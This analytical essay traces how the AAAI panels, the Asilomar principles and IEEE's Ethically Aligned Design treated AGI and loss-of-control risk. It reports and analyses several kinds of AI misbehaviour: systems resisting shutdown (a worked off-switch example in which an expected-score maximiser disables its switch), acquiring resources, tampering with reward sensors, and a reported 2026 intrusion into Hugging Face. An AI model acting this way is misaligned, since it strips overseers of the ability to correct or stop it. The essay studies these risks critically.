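Many respondents did expect such a mixture to be necessary. In the reasoning chapter, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any AI that reasons at a human level. Symbolic AI works with explicit facts and rules, as a program that proves theorems does, while a language model learns statistical patterns from text. Some AAAI members have spent decades on symbolic methods, so the survey may have reached more people who favour them than a survey of a machine learning conference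 would. Their experience might make them better judges of what large models lack, or too attached to their own approach. In comments on AI research, AAAI (2025) also advised the US government that language models had exposed technical limitations and that funding should support many approaches. It added that neural networks had themselves once been underappreciated.

Doubts about scaling did not imply doubts about AGI. Mackworth, a member of both panels, chaired the chapter on embodied AI, which identifies no intrinsic obstacles so far to building embodied agents that perform at or above human level. It suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the components.

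It is also unclear what respondents meant by AGI. IBM's *Beyond big models* quoted Rossi as saying that different people mean different things by the term, and that AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it. News coverage of the survey also used different definitions. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described AGI as systems that learn at least as effectively as people. *AI researchers doubt current models will lead to achieving human intelligence* (2025), an El País article reproduced by the Spanish research institute ELLIS Alicante, quoted a specialist who said AGI must have the same competence and complexity as human intelligence. The specialist's definition is probably harder to meet, since a machine could learn as effectively as people and still lack many other things they have.

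In another question, 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose AGI. A related position paper from the month before the report, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), argues that talk of AGI worsens six obstacles to setting useful research goals. It recommends goals that are more specific, more varied and chosen more inclusively. The survey result supports this position less than it may seem, because few people would openly reject an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and a researcher who wanted to build AGI safely had to choose between two things they valued.

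Respondents also answered a question about halting AGI research. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), a minority wanted a halt until people could fully control such systems, while the majority opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. The majority's position doesn't show confidence that AGI is safe, because a person who thinks a halt unenforceable might be as worried about catastrophe as anyone who wants one. Full control is also a demanding condition, and some opponents might have accepted a halt with a weaker one.

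The same is true of the question on scaling, because a person can doubt that scaling will work and still fear losing control of AI built some other way. Russell, for example, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling, without any comparable effort to understand what was going on, had always seemed misplaced to him, according to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*. He also co-chaired the chapter that called loss of control an obvious consequence of building more capable machines.

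### How the report was received

Rossi announced the report at AAAI's annual conference. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) introduced it as an attempt to describe where the whole field was heading, but many news articles reduced it to the result on scaling. Live Science's headline called current models a "dead end", and TechSpot wrote of a "losing strategy". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed this view to a panel of hundreds of researchers, conflating the 25 panel members with the survey respondents.

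The headlines overstated the answers, because a method that falls short of AGI by itself isn't a dead end if it can form part of a system that gets there. Live Science also changed the question's "current AI approaches" to large language models, and applied the 76% to all 475 respondents. If about as many people answered the AGI questions as answered those on ethics and safety, 76% would be around 120 people. Gizmodo did quote the report's milder summary, which called the AGI answers "cautious yet forward-moving". RTInsights used similar wording in its headline, "cautious optimism".

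In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report chapter he chaired, Brooks described seventy years of excessive hype about AI alongside a steady supply of useful new technology. He thought the current wave had introduced AI to perhaps most people in the world, and that they lacked the tools to judge many of the claims about it. Mezha, a Ukrainian news site, reported that 79% of the survey's respondents agreed that public perceptions of AI's abilities were unrealistic, and that 74% thought hype was driving research. Some of the coverage exaggerated in the opposite direction.

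The report attracted less notice on GreaterWrong, a site for reading forums about catastrophic risk, where van der Weij wrote in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that he had not seen anyone post the report or its survey. He began his summary with the 76% figure, as the newspapers had. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *"AI" == "vehicle"?*, recommended the whole report but concentrated on Brooks's chapter.

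AAAI then held webinars on individual chapters. UMBC, a university in Maryland, advertised one on AGI for 16 June 2025 with Russell, Horvitz and Holger Hoos, a specialist in automated reasoning. In December, AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presented a video discussion with the same speakers, probably a recording of the webinar. It brought together Horvitz, who had convened the first panel, and Russell, who had helped write the second panel's case for taking loss of control seriously. UMBC's *AAAI webinar* listed Brooks, Dietterich, Stone and the AI critic Gary Marcus as the speakers on the perception and reality chapter, and AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) presented the video discussion of that chapter on 2 January. AIhub published *AAAI presidential panel AI reasoning* (2026) a week later. None of these three discussions was on the ethics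 and safety chapter.

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which helps American computer scientists identify directions for research, produced a parallel report in July 2025. Its task force held roundtables with AAAI Fellows, researchers AAAI has honoured for their work, during and shortly after the conference where Rossi announced her panel's report. It then held more with other AI researchers. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) described the project as complementary to the AAAI panel and attributed its ideas to its authors, not to the people consulted. Both projects drew on AAAI's senior members, so, like the AI100 panels, they were not independent of each other.

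### The scepticism of 2025 in the light of later systems

AI systems have become much more capable since the survey, but it is hard to tell whether the 76% were wrong. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reported a result from the same month as the AAAI report. In a Turing test run by researchers at UC San Diego, people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. In an invited comment for Nature, four other scholars at the university later considered whether AGI had already arrived. Introducing their work, Johnson wrote that the long-anticipated future "is here".

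A sceptic could accept the Turing test result without changing their answer to the survey, because a convincing conversation doesn't require episodic memory or continual learning, two of the abilities The Decoder had listed. A supporter of the Nature comment might reply that people with severe memory loss are still generally intelligent, so a machine with similar limits might be too. The two would then disagree about what counts as AGI, which a higher test score would not resolve.

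*A Definition of AGI* proposes a measurable standard for AGI based on human cognition. It argues that without a concrete definition, nobody can see how far specialised AI remains from human-level thinking. The standard would make some disputes easier to settle, but only among people who accept it. The Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* suggests that tests for AGI may not be the best measure of AI's abilities and effects. A system that fails such a test could still replace workers or break into computers.

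The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. In early 2025 developers were already training models to work through problems in many steps. The reasoning chapter treats these "large reasoning models" as a promising area of research, so it is unclear whether respondents counted them as a current approach to be scaled or as something new. If a future system that everyone accepts as AGI combines a very large model with better memory and training, both sides could claim to have been right. The survey's sceptics therefore made a prediction that is hard to refute, much as the first panel did when it called radical outcomes unlikely without giving a date.

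Later events bear more directly on the ethics and safety chapter. Conitzer and Russell had asked what early warning signs of AI escaping control might look like. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which was arguably one such sign. The models had to carry out a chain of actions toward a goal, so the incident is also evidence against a strong version of the view that current systems cannot plan. It doesn't show that they can plan over months, or that a larger model would become AGI.

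### Comparison with the panel of 2008–09

The two reports differ most on whether people might lose control of AI.

| Subject | 2009 interim report | 2025 ethics and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale loss of control | The panel "overall" doubted it | The chairs set out an argument for it and ask for early warning signs |
| Where the concern comes from | Novels, films and futurists | Turing, and the difficulty of specifying objectives |
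| Main message | Researchers should tell the public that radical outcomes are unlikely | Society lacks the technical and regulatory means to deal with the risks |
| Verifying AI systems | Researchers should develop better methods | Proof may be "hopeless in the age of neural networks" |
| Autonomous weapons | Machines might one day choose targets | Already in use |

Some of these changes reflect events rather than opinions. Autonomous weapons, once only a prospect, became real, and neural networks, which are much harder to analyse than hand-written rules, became dominant in the field. The change on loss of control needs another explanation, because in March 2025 nobody had seen AI escape control on a large scale.

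Individual researchers may have changed their minds. Seven people sat on both panels: Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Bart Selman, Stone and Milind Tambe. Selman had noticed a change of sentiment among his colleagues by about 2014, and in the same year Horvitz proposed that the One Hundred Year Study investigate how loss of control might come about. This suggests that the two chairs of the first panel took the question more seriously than they had in their interim report. The 2025 report doesn't record what the other five had come to think about it, and the members weren't asked about the 2009 claims again.

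Changes in membership could also explain much of the difference. Eighteen of the 25 members were new, and Rossi chose them herself. One of them was Russell, who had chaired the 2013 conference session on what would happen if AI succeeded. Bengio and other outside contributors widened the range of people involved.

The best explanation for the wording is probably who wrote each chapter. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman summarised a whole panel in a few pages, which tended to leave out minority opinions like McAllester's. Rossi's panel divided its work among chapter chairs, and none of the seven veterans chaired ethics and safety. That chapter's two chairs had an established interest in the subject, and its first reference is to a 2016 article in which Conitzer asked where the philosophical scrutiny of AI was. Other chapters have quite different emphases. The chapter on AI agents, chaired by Virginia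 Dignum and Michael Wooldridge, includes safety and ethical alignment among its research challenges but doesn't discuss agents escaping human control, although agents are the systems most able to act without supervision.

Authorship cannot be the whole explanation, however. The members worked on the report together for months and had plenty of opportunity to object, yet it contains no dissent from the chapter's argument. In 2009, a panel that included many of the field's senior figures had let its chairs publish the opposite message. By 2025, prominent AI researchers were at least willing to publish the argument that humans could lose control of AI under their professional society's name, though it is less certain that most of them believed it.

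## The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

In 2017, a meeting at Asilomar produced 23 principles for AI, five of which concern longer-term issues, including superintelligence and threats to humanity's existence. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, hosted the meeting. The institute is not a professional society and has no power over researchers, but many leading members of AAAI took part. Those attending included Francesca Rossi, who chaired the second AAAI panel, which reported eight years later, and Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the panel's chapter on ethics and safety.

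### The 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico

The institute had held its first AI conference in Puerto Rico two years earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), two open letters followed, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons, and tens of thousands of people signed and supported them. Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, wrote the research agenda that accompanied the letter on beneficial AI, and AAAI's magazine published it.

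"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divided the technical work into four problems. Verification concerns whether engineers built a system correctly, and validity concerns whether they built the right system. Security concerns whether attackers can manipulate the system, and control concerns whether people can still correct it after it starts to go wrong.

The institute then paid for some of this research. Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum that all 37 teams funded by its first grants presented their work at a two-day workshop just before the Asilomar conference. He said the talks were full of equations, and recalled the computer scientist Moshe Vardi's remark that a field has succeeded once its talks become boring. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Russell, Rossi, Conitzer and Bart Selman among the grant winners who spoke. Some of the people who later voted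 on the principles had therefore received money from the organisers. They probably won the grants because they already cared about the subject, but they were not a random sample of AI researchers.

### Who came to Asilomar

The main conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017. Conn named more than 150 attendees, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Larry Page of Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook, along with economists, philosophers, lawyers and arms control specialists. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for the event and spoke on its superintelligence panel.

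Five of the seven members of the scientific organising committee were also involved in AAAI's panels. Eric Horvitz and Selman had chaired the first panel, and Rossi, Russell and Peter Norvig later contributed to the 2025 report. At least four other members of the first panel attended: Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng. The Asilomar principles and the 2025 report come partly from the same people, so they aren't independent evidence.

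Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) is the fullest account by a participant, a blogger who said he was unqualified to attend. He called the conference partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. In a talk about breaking the taboo on the subject, one speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who had hidden his work on it from his professor, who was also secretly working on it.

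The programme made it easier for sceptics to come. It offered sessions on jobs, law and ethics, with one afternoon on superintelligence in the middle, so researchers could tell colleagues they were there for the respectable topics. According to Slate Star Codex, this worked very well. Many public sceptics of superintelligence heard prestigious speakers call for safety research and the audience applaud. The conference created a shared belief that everyone valued the work, one "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed."

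That remark affects how to interpret the vote at the end of the meeting. If researchers had been hiding their concern, the profession's earlier statements understated it, and the meeting brought it into the open. But applause from famous colleagues can also discourage people from admitting doubts, so the vote could reflect either effect, or both.

### How the organisers drafted the list

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) sets out the procedure:

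1. The organisers read earlier reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views about how to manage it.
2. They looked for overlaps and simplifications, and reduced the list to a set of principles.
3. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, who proposed changes and additions, and revised the set significantly.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, improved some and wrote several new ones. In several cases they produced competing versions of a single principle.
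5. The organisers surveyed all attendees on every version, and kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

The small-group discussions varied widely, so the written feedback depended partly on who was moderating. At the Slate Star Codex blogger's table, a Harvard professor explained the moral ideas behind each suggestion and led the group to an answer that seemed obviously correct in hindsight. The blogger's friends at other tables described everything from eye-rolling to arguments that nearly turned into fights.

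### What a 90% threshold does to a list

In a vote of 150 people, sixteen objectors could keep a sentence out, which favours weak wording. Nearly everyone who thinks AI will surpass people within fifty years also thinks it might do so someday, and many others accept only the milder claim. Weakening the wording therefore adds supporters and loses few. A group that wants a sentence about superintelligence on the list has to keep weakening it until most of the sceptics can accept it.

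Principle 19, "Capability Caution", looks like a product of this process. It notes the lack of consensus and says people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The institute's account doesn't include the rejected versions of any principle, so outsiders cannot trace how the wording changed. But the published comments show how differently signatories understood the final text.

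Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the Capability Caution principle, which advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions. But it bothered him because he thought it implied an immediate danger that AI would soon become superhuman, which he considered a distraction from job losses and from terrorists using AI to kill. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported the principle for almost the opposite reason. He argued that cryptographers plan for the worst case, so safety researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as it possibly can.

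Weld's discomfort had some basis in the text. The sentence warns against assuming that AI has limits, but not against overconfidence in the other direction. The AI100 panel's statement a few months earlier that a race of superhuman robots was probably impossible arguably violates it, while a confident prediction of superintelligence in 2045 does not.

The threshold also applied to each principle separately, so up to 10% of participants could have opposed any one of them. This means that fewer than 90% may have supported the whole list. If a different 10% had opposed each of ten principles, no participant would have supported all of them, though this is unlikely because doubters usually object to several related items.

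### The 23 principles

The final text has three groups, which Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives in full.

| Group | What the principles cover |
|---|---|
| Research issues (1–5) | Aiming for beneficial intelligence; funding research on beneficial use; exchange between researchers and policymakers; a cooperative and open research culture; cooperation between teams so that they do not cut corners on safety |
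| Ethics and values (6–18) | Safety; finding out why a system caused harm; explaining judicial decisions; the responsibility of designers; alignment with human values; dignity, rights and cultural diversity; control over personal data; liberty; wide benefits; shared prosperity; human choice over what to delegate; respect for civic processes; avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| Longer-term issues (19–23) | Capability caution; the importance of advanced AI; planning for risks; strict control of self-improving systems; superintelligence for the common good |

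The groups of principles do not separate catastrophic risk cleanly from near-term ethics concerns. The principles on value alignment and human control are listed under ethics and values, though both are central to preventing loss of control. The principle against cutting corners on safety can apply to a chatbot or to superintelligence. Attendees worried that two teams close to building superintelligence might each skip safety tests for fear that the other would finish first.

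None of the principles mentions discrimination or bias, although speakers discussed biased algorithms at the conference and bias is among the most common near-term concerns about AI. The closest principle is a general commitment to human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity.

### The longer-term principles compared with the rest

Principle 20 states that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and deserves care and resources to match. The word "could" allows people who think such a change is unlikely to accept the principle. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who represented IEEE at the meeting, thought that AI would bring profound change even before it became advanced, and that people were bad at planning so far ahead.

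Principle 21, the list's clearest statement about catastrophic risk, requires planning and mitigation for risks from AI, especially "catastrophic or existential" ones, "commensurate with their expected impact". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's future. Expected impact is normally the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a one-in-ten chance of it amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. The principle doesn't specify a probability, so people who believe either probability can sign it.

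Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. I. J. Good had called this process an intelligence explosion, and in 2009 the AAAI panel had doubted that one would happen. The Asilomar participants didn't need to settle that question, because the rule applies only if someone builds such a system. The word "designed" may leave a gap, since a company could build a system to write software and later find that it can also improve itself. The principle also leaves open which measures count as strict and who would impose them.

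Under principle 23, developers should build superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity, not of one state or organisation. The principle permits superintelligence under these conditions, and no other principle on the list prohibits it.

Some of the nearer-term principles are easier to check. If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why, which investigators can test after any given accident. An AI system involved in a court's decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. People should have the right to access, manage and control the data they generate. A legislature could turn each of these into a rule without first agreeing on how powerful AI will become.

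The participants agreed on transparency, which can be checked, at a time when researchers often could not provide it. Slate Star Codex reported that speakers kept returning to the problem that most modern machine learning systems cannot give reasons for their choices. The blog gave the hypothetical example of a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and is told that nobody can know.

Other near-term principles are as vague as any on superintelligence. Under one, AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", which almost any company could claim its product does. A principle's precision therefore depends partly on its subject. Laws and courts already deal with privacy and with explaining decisions, so the drafters could borrow from them. They had no comparable model for superintelligence or for distributing AI's benefits fairly.

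Most of the principles use "should". Only three use the stronger "must", and two of those are longer-term principles, on catastrophic risk and self-improving systems. The third concerns liberty and personal data. Participants were apparently willing to use firm language about catastrophe when the wording did not specify how much effort was required.

### Signatories and the California legislature

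The institute put the principles online for anyone to sign. Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300 endorsements soon after the meeting, 880 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The total later reached 5,720. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* divides it into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, so the researchers' share fell from about 38% to 31%. The others included Stephen Hawking and Musk. The counts do not show what share of researchers agreed with the principles, because those who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign.

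California's legislature passed a resolution on 30 August 2018 endorsing the principles as guiding values for AI development and policy. The resolution created no duties. The Future of Life Institute (2018) said the adoption was unanimous and described the principles as the most widely adopted effort of their kind.

Five years later, State Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced a nearly identical resolution. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis for members voting on the resolution, shows how freely politicians could interpret the list. According to the analysis, the principles were meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, though none of them mentions corporate profits. Hoover's own statement included fairness among the principles, but none of them covers fairness in AI systems.

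The committee's staff also wrote that the measure did not specifically address the existential threat that a group of AI researchers and executives had warned of that May, although Principle 21, which the analysis reproduces in full, refers to existential risks by name. Perhaps the staff meant only that the measure had no specific remedy. Either way, the longer-term principles made little impression on them, and they recommended the list mainly as a guide to matters such as facial recognition, number-plate readers and automated decisions. No organisation registered support or opposition. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) records that the measure had reached a judiciary committee by late August of that year.

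Legislators can easily pass a text that nobody opposes, because doing so requires nothing of them. California's votes are good evidence that legislators found the principles attractive but weak evidence that they intended to act on catastrophic risk.

### Criticisms and the organisers' replies

Slate Star Codex called most of the principles "generic platitudes" and described watching brilliant people debate them as funny. Gizmodo also described the goal of "beneficial intelligence" as vague. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped organise the meeting, replied that the vagueness was a strength at such an early stage. He hoped people would interpret the goal in many ways, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools and did not merely make them faster and stronger.

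Aguirre's defence works for a text meant to start a discussion, and the institute did describe the principles as "aspirational goals". It works less well if the principles are meant to guide conduct, because developers who can choose the interpretation can usually find one that permits what they already planned. Gizmodo itself took capability caution to mean that people should never underestimate artificial superintelligence, which is much stronger than avoiding assumptions about AI's limits.

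Another weakness was that developers could break every principle without penalty. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, answered that norms influence behaviour even without law. He pointed to the United States, which had not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but, he said, followed it because breaking such a strong norm would have serious consequences. In 2024, however, the US government agreed to send such mines to Ukraine, setting the norm aside when the military reasons seemed strong enough. Gizmodo had raised a similar worry that a company earning enormous profits from a dangerous superintelligence might accept the world's condemnation.

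Lin criticized speakers for talking a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values were. He warned that a system perfectly aligned with the wrong values could be a terrible technology or even a weapon.

Technical researchers at the meeting had a partial answer in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers specify a goal and reward a system for behaviour that comes closer to it. In the inverse method, the system observes behaviour and works out what goal would explain it. A machine could then learn people's values by watching them, without anyone first writing them down. But people often act against their own values and may have no consistent set of goals to discover. Someone would still have to choose whose behaviour the machine should learn from, which is close to Lin's original question.

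A related proposal bears on Conitzer and Russell's later argument about systems that resist being switched off. Under this proposal, a system would be uncertain what people want and would treat their actions as information about their wishes. An attempt to switch the system off would then be evidence that it should stop, so it would have less reason to resist. Slate Star Codex reported that technical people thought this possible, but only if researchers rebuilt reinforcement learning from the ground up. The blog took this as a reason to study safety early, before the field settled on other methods. The principles called for alignment without favouring any method.

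Rossi criticised the alignment principle as too narrow because it covers only "highly autonomous" systems. She wanted it to include systems that work closely with a person who makes the final decision. For instance, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic program needs to know that it weighs missed cancers against false alarms the same way the doctor does.

The organisers responded less to concerns about the narrow range of attendees. Attendance was by invitation, and most attendees were American or European. Slate Star Codex reported that participants realised they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers, whose help they might need to prevent an arms race. The blog asked any such researchers among its readers to get in touch. Aguirre told Gizmodo that the institute hoped to involve very diverse groups while basing the process on the knowledge of people who build AI.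 It later published the principles in several languages, including Chinese and Russian, which let more people sign them but gave those people no part in the wording.

### Comparison with other guidelines

Dozens of companies, governments and charities published their own AI principles in the same period. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019), compared 84 such documents. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and justice or fairness in 68. Non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy were also common. *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues (2020), sorted 36 documents into eight themes, including privacy, accountability, safety and human control.

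Neither study had a category for catastrophic risk, so their totals don't show how many documents mention it. A sentence about extinction might be counted under avoiding harm or under safety, along with sentences about ordinary hazards such as faulty brakes. The lack of a category suggests that the subject was not common enough to stand out when researchers grouped similar passages. The Asilomar list was unusual in giving it its own section.

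### Later statements and the limits of a signature

From 2023, the most prominent statements made demands of companies and governments, and their organisers sought signatures from the wider public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and 31,810 people signed. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The institute's 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. It has drawn 106,385 signatures, more than eighteen times as many as the Asilomar principles. The institute has also publicised a declaration of 33 "Pro-Human" principles,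 one of which would make some AI executives criminally liable for egregious harm. Experts also continued to meet. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026) followed deliberations among more than 100 experts, but the conference's secretariat adopted the text in its own name.

Signing the 2017 principles required less commitment than signing the pause letter, which meant taking a side on something laboratories were doing that month. Nobody at Asilomar had to choose between the 23 principles or rank them, so Weld, who was much more worried about jobs than about superhuman machines, could sign the same page as Yampolskiy. The signatures are good evidence that prominent researchers would put their names to the words "catastrophic or existential risks" in 2017, which many of them might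 have avoided in 2009. They don't show how much money or time anyone thought those risks deserved.

The signatures are even weaker evidence about conduct. Garbowski, in a 2018 article, described the principles as guidelines that industry representatives and researchers "have accepted to follow", but signatories made no commitment that anyone could check. Research leaders at DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI endorsed the list, which included cooperating to avoid cutting corners on safety. Six years later, the institute that organised the list asked laboratories to stop training their largest models, so it evidently did not think their endorsement had been enough.

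## IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and its chapter on superintelligence

About three weeks before the Asilomar meeting, IEEE published a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide to AI ethics with a seven-page chapter on AGI and superintelligence. The chapter asked developers to build systems that let people switch them off, and asked research organisations to set up review boards for their most ambitious projects. IEEE kept the chapter in a second draft a year later, but left it out of the first full edition in 2019 for what it called timing reasons.

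### The initiative and the status of its guide

More than a hundred people from AI research, law, philosophy, government and business contributed to IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). They belonged to the IEEE Global Initiative, a programme whose two main outputs, according to IEEE, are the guide and suggested subjects for technical standards. They divided into committees, and each committee wrote a chapter. The first version had eight chapters, on general principles, building values into AI systems, research methods, AGI and superintelligence, personal data, autonomous weapons, economics and law.

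IEEE invited public comments on this version until March 2017 and released the second that December. By then IEEE counted several hundred participants from six continents, and new committees had added chapters on subjects such as classical ethics and machines that respond to emotions.

Several participants also worked on other responses to AI risk. Kay Firth-Butterfield, the initiative's vice chair, represented IEEE at Asilomar. The executive committee included Francesca Rossi, who later appointed AAAI's second panel, and Virginia Dignum, who co-chaired that panel's chapter on AI agents. As with the AAAI panels and the Asilomar principles, these documents agree partly because some of the same people worked on them.

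The guide's official status confused at least one reader. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, commented on the second draft and asked IEEE to notify it if the text became an official guideline. In an editorial note to that comment, IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* explained that the guide was an official IEEE document, but that it contained the opinions of the experts who wrote it and was not an approved statement of IEEE's position.

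An IEEE standard is harder for companies to ignore than *Ethically Aligned Design*. A working group drafts detailed requirements and IEEE adopts them after a ballot, so a company can claim to meet the standard and an auditor can check the claim. Many of the recommendations in *Ethically Aligned Design* are too general for an auditor to test. Companies can still ignore a standard, though, unless a law or a contract requires them to follow it.

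### The chapter's four concerns

By 2019 Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah chaired the committee on AGI and superintelligence. Bourgon worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep superintelligence from harming people. Mallah worked at the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the Asilomar meeting. The chapter therefore came from people who already took catastrophic risk seriously, and it isn't evidence that engineers in general did.

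The committee used "AGI" loosely to mean "future highly capable AI systems", and took its definition of superintelligence from a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom. It organised the chapter around four issues.

| Issue | Reason for concern | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable | A mistake in a system's goal or training can have much larger effects | More safety research as capabilities grow, with five technical goals |
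| Developers may find it hard to add safety to a system later | Some methods produce systems that people can barely understand or change | Choose methods early that lead to systems people can align with their interests |
| Researchers will face harder ethical and safety questions | Researchers tend to be optimistic about their own work, and some AI systems might themselves deserve moral consideration | Review boards, and designs that turn out well whoever operates them |
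| AI could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution | A good outcome is not guaranteed, and commercial pressure discourages openness | Share safety research, protect people who report poor practice, and build superintelligence only for everyone's benefit |

The committee listed several ways a system with a badly specified goal could misbehave. It might take control of its reward signal; for example, a cleaning robot might cover its dirt sensor so that it detects no dirt. It might work well in training but fail in unfamiliar settings. It might also try a harmful action to learn what happens.

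The committee also expected capable systems to acquire resources and protect themselves, as Conitzer and Russell later did in AAAI's 2025 report, but it qualified the claim more carefully. It thought these tendencies "likely by default" unless the system's goal explicitly discouraged them, which implies that engineers could prevent them.

The five technical goals were to:

- study known safety problems;
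- make systems whose reasoning people can understand;
- build secure environments for testing dangerous ones;
- make systems fail gracefully when conditions change or their abilities suddenly grow;
- make sure that operators can correct them.

These goals are much more specific than anything in AAAI's 2009 interim report, and researchers could start on all five with the systems they already had.

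The committee modelled its proposed review boards on those in medicine and the social sciences, which check studies before they begin. Impartial experts would follow an AI project from its start, and the organisation would decide in advance which events would trigger a special review. The committee suggested three such events: a system doing dramatically better than expected, improving itself rapidly, or resisting correction. It named Google DeepMind and Lucid AI as companies that already had review boards.

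The chapter doesn't specify whether a board could stop a project. Each organisation would also set up its own board, so an impatient company could choose agreeable members or ignore their advice. The committee on research methods proposed stronger oversight for ordinary products, with an independent, internationally coordinated body checking whether they met ethical criteria. It cited a proposal for a regulator of algorithms modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Its examples of products included software for parking cars and a companion robot that was supposed to watch children. *Ethically Aligned Design* thus recommended outside oversight for a household robot but only internal boards for projects that might lead to superintelligence. The committees probably didn't intend this difference, since each wrote its own chapter.

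The committee wanted researchers to discuss safety problems freely across companies and countries, and to be able to tell the wider community, without fear of retaliation, if their own laboratory fell behind best practice. For other research, it thought laboratories should weigh the benefits of publishing against the risks. The committee took its norm that superintelligence should serve all humanity from Bostrom's book, and the Asilomar participants adopted a very similar sentence a few weeks later. Because the two documents share a source, they shouldn't count as two groups reaching the same principle independently.

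### Building systems that people can correct

The committee called a system that accepts correction "corrigible", a term it took from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. Operators can shut down or modify a corrigible system. At a minimum, the system doesn't resist them, and it helps if the job is difficult.

A simple example shows why this is hard to achieve. Suppose a robot scores 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if someone switches it off first. If there is a 30% chance of that, its expected score is 7. If it disables the switch, its expected score rises to 10. A robot that always picks the action with the highest expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

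Engineers could try to fix this by awarding points for being switched off:

- At 5 points, the robot can expect 8.5 with the switch working, still less than the 10 it gets by disabling it.
- At 15 points, the robot would do better switched off than working, so it might misbehave to alarm its operators into pressing the switch.
- At exactly 10 points, it has no reason to prefer either outcome.

The engineers would have to keep this balance exact as the robot's prospects changed. Even then, the robot would have no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in any machine it built. It wouldn't resist its operators, but the committee wanted it to help them where possible.

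The example assumes a robot that maximises a fixed score, knows about the switch and can reach it. Few systems in 2016 met all these conditions. In the approach that participants discussed at Asilomar, the system has no fixed score to maximise and is unsure what people want.

Corrigibility also conflicts with another of the committee's recommendations, that good outcomes should depend as little as possible on the virtue of a system's operators. A system that always lets its operators modify it will serve whoever controls it, including a thief or a dictator. A system that reliably does good under bad operators must sometimes refuse them, and it might also refuse good operators who are trying to fix a mistake. The chapter doesn't discuss this conflict, but one compromise would be to let any operator shut the system down and require several people to approve a change to its goals.

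### Safety by design

The committee argued that developers should deal with such problems early, and used the programming language C as an example. C marks the end of a piece of text in memory with a special character. Its designers preferred this to recording the text's length at the start because it saved memory and made the code more elegant. A program could easily check a recorded length before copying the text, but one that copies until it reaches the marker may not check whether the text fits in the space available. If the text is too long, it spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can use it to take over the program. The committee described such attacks as still among the most common and damaging in software.

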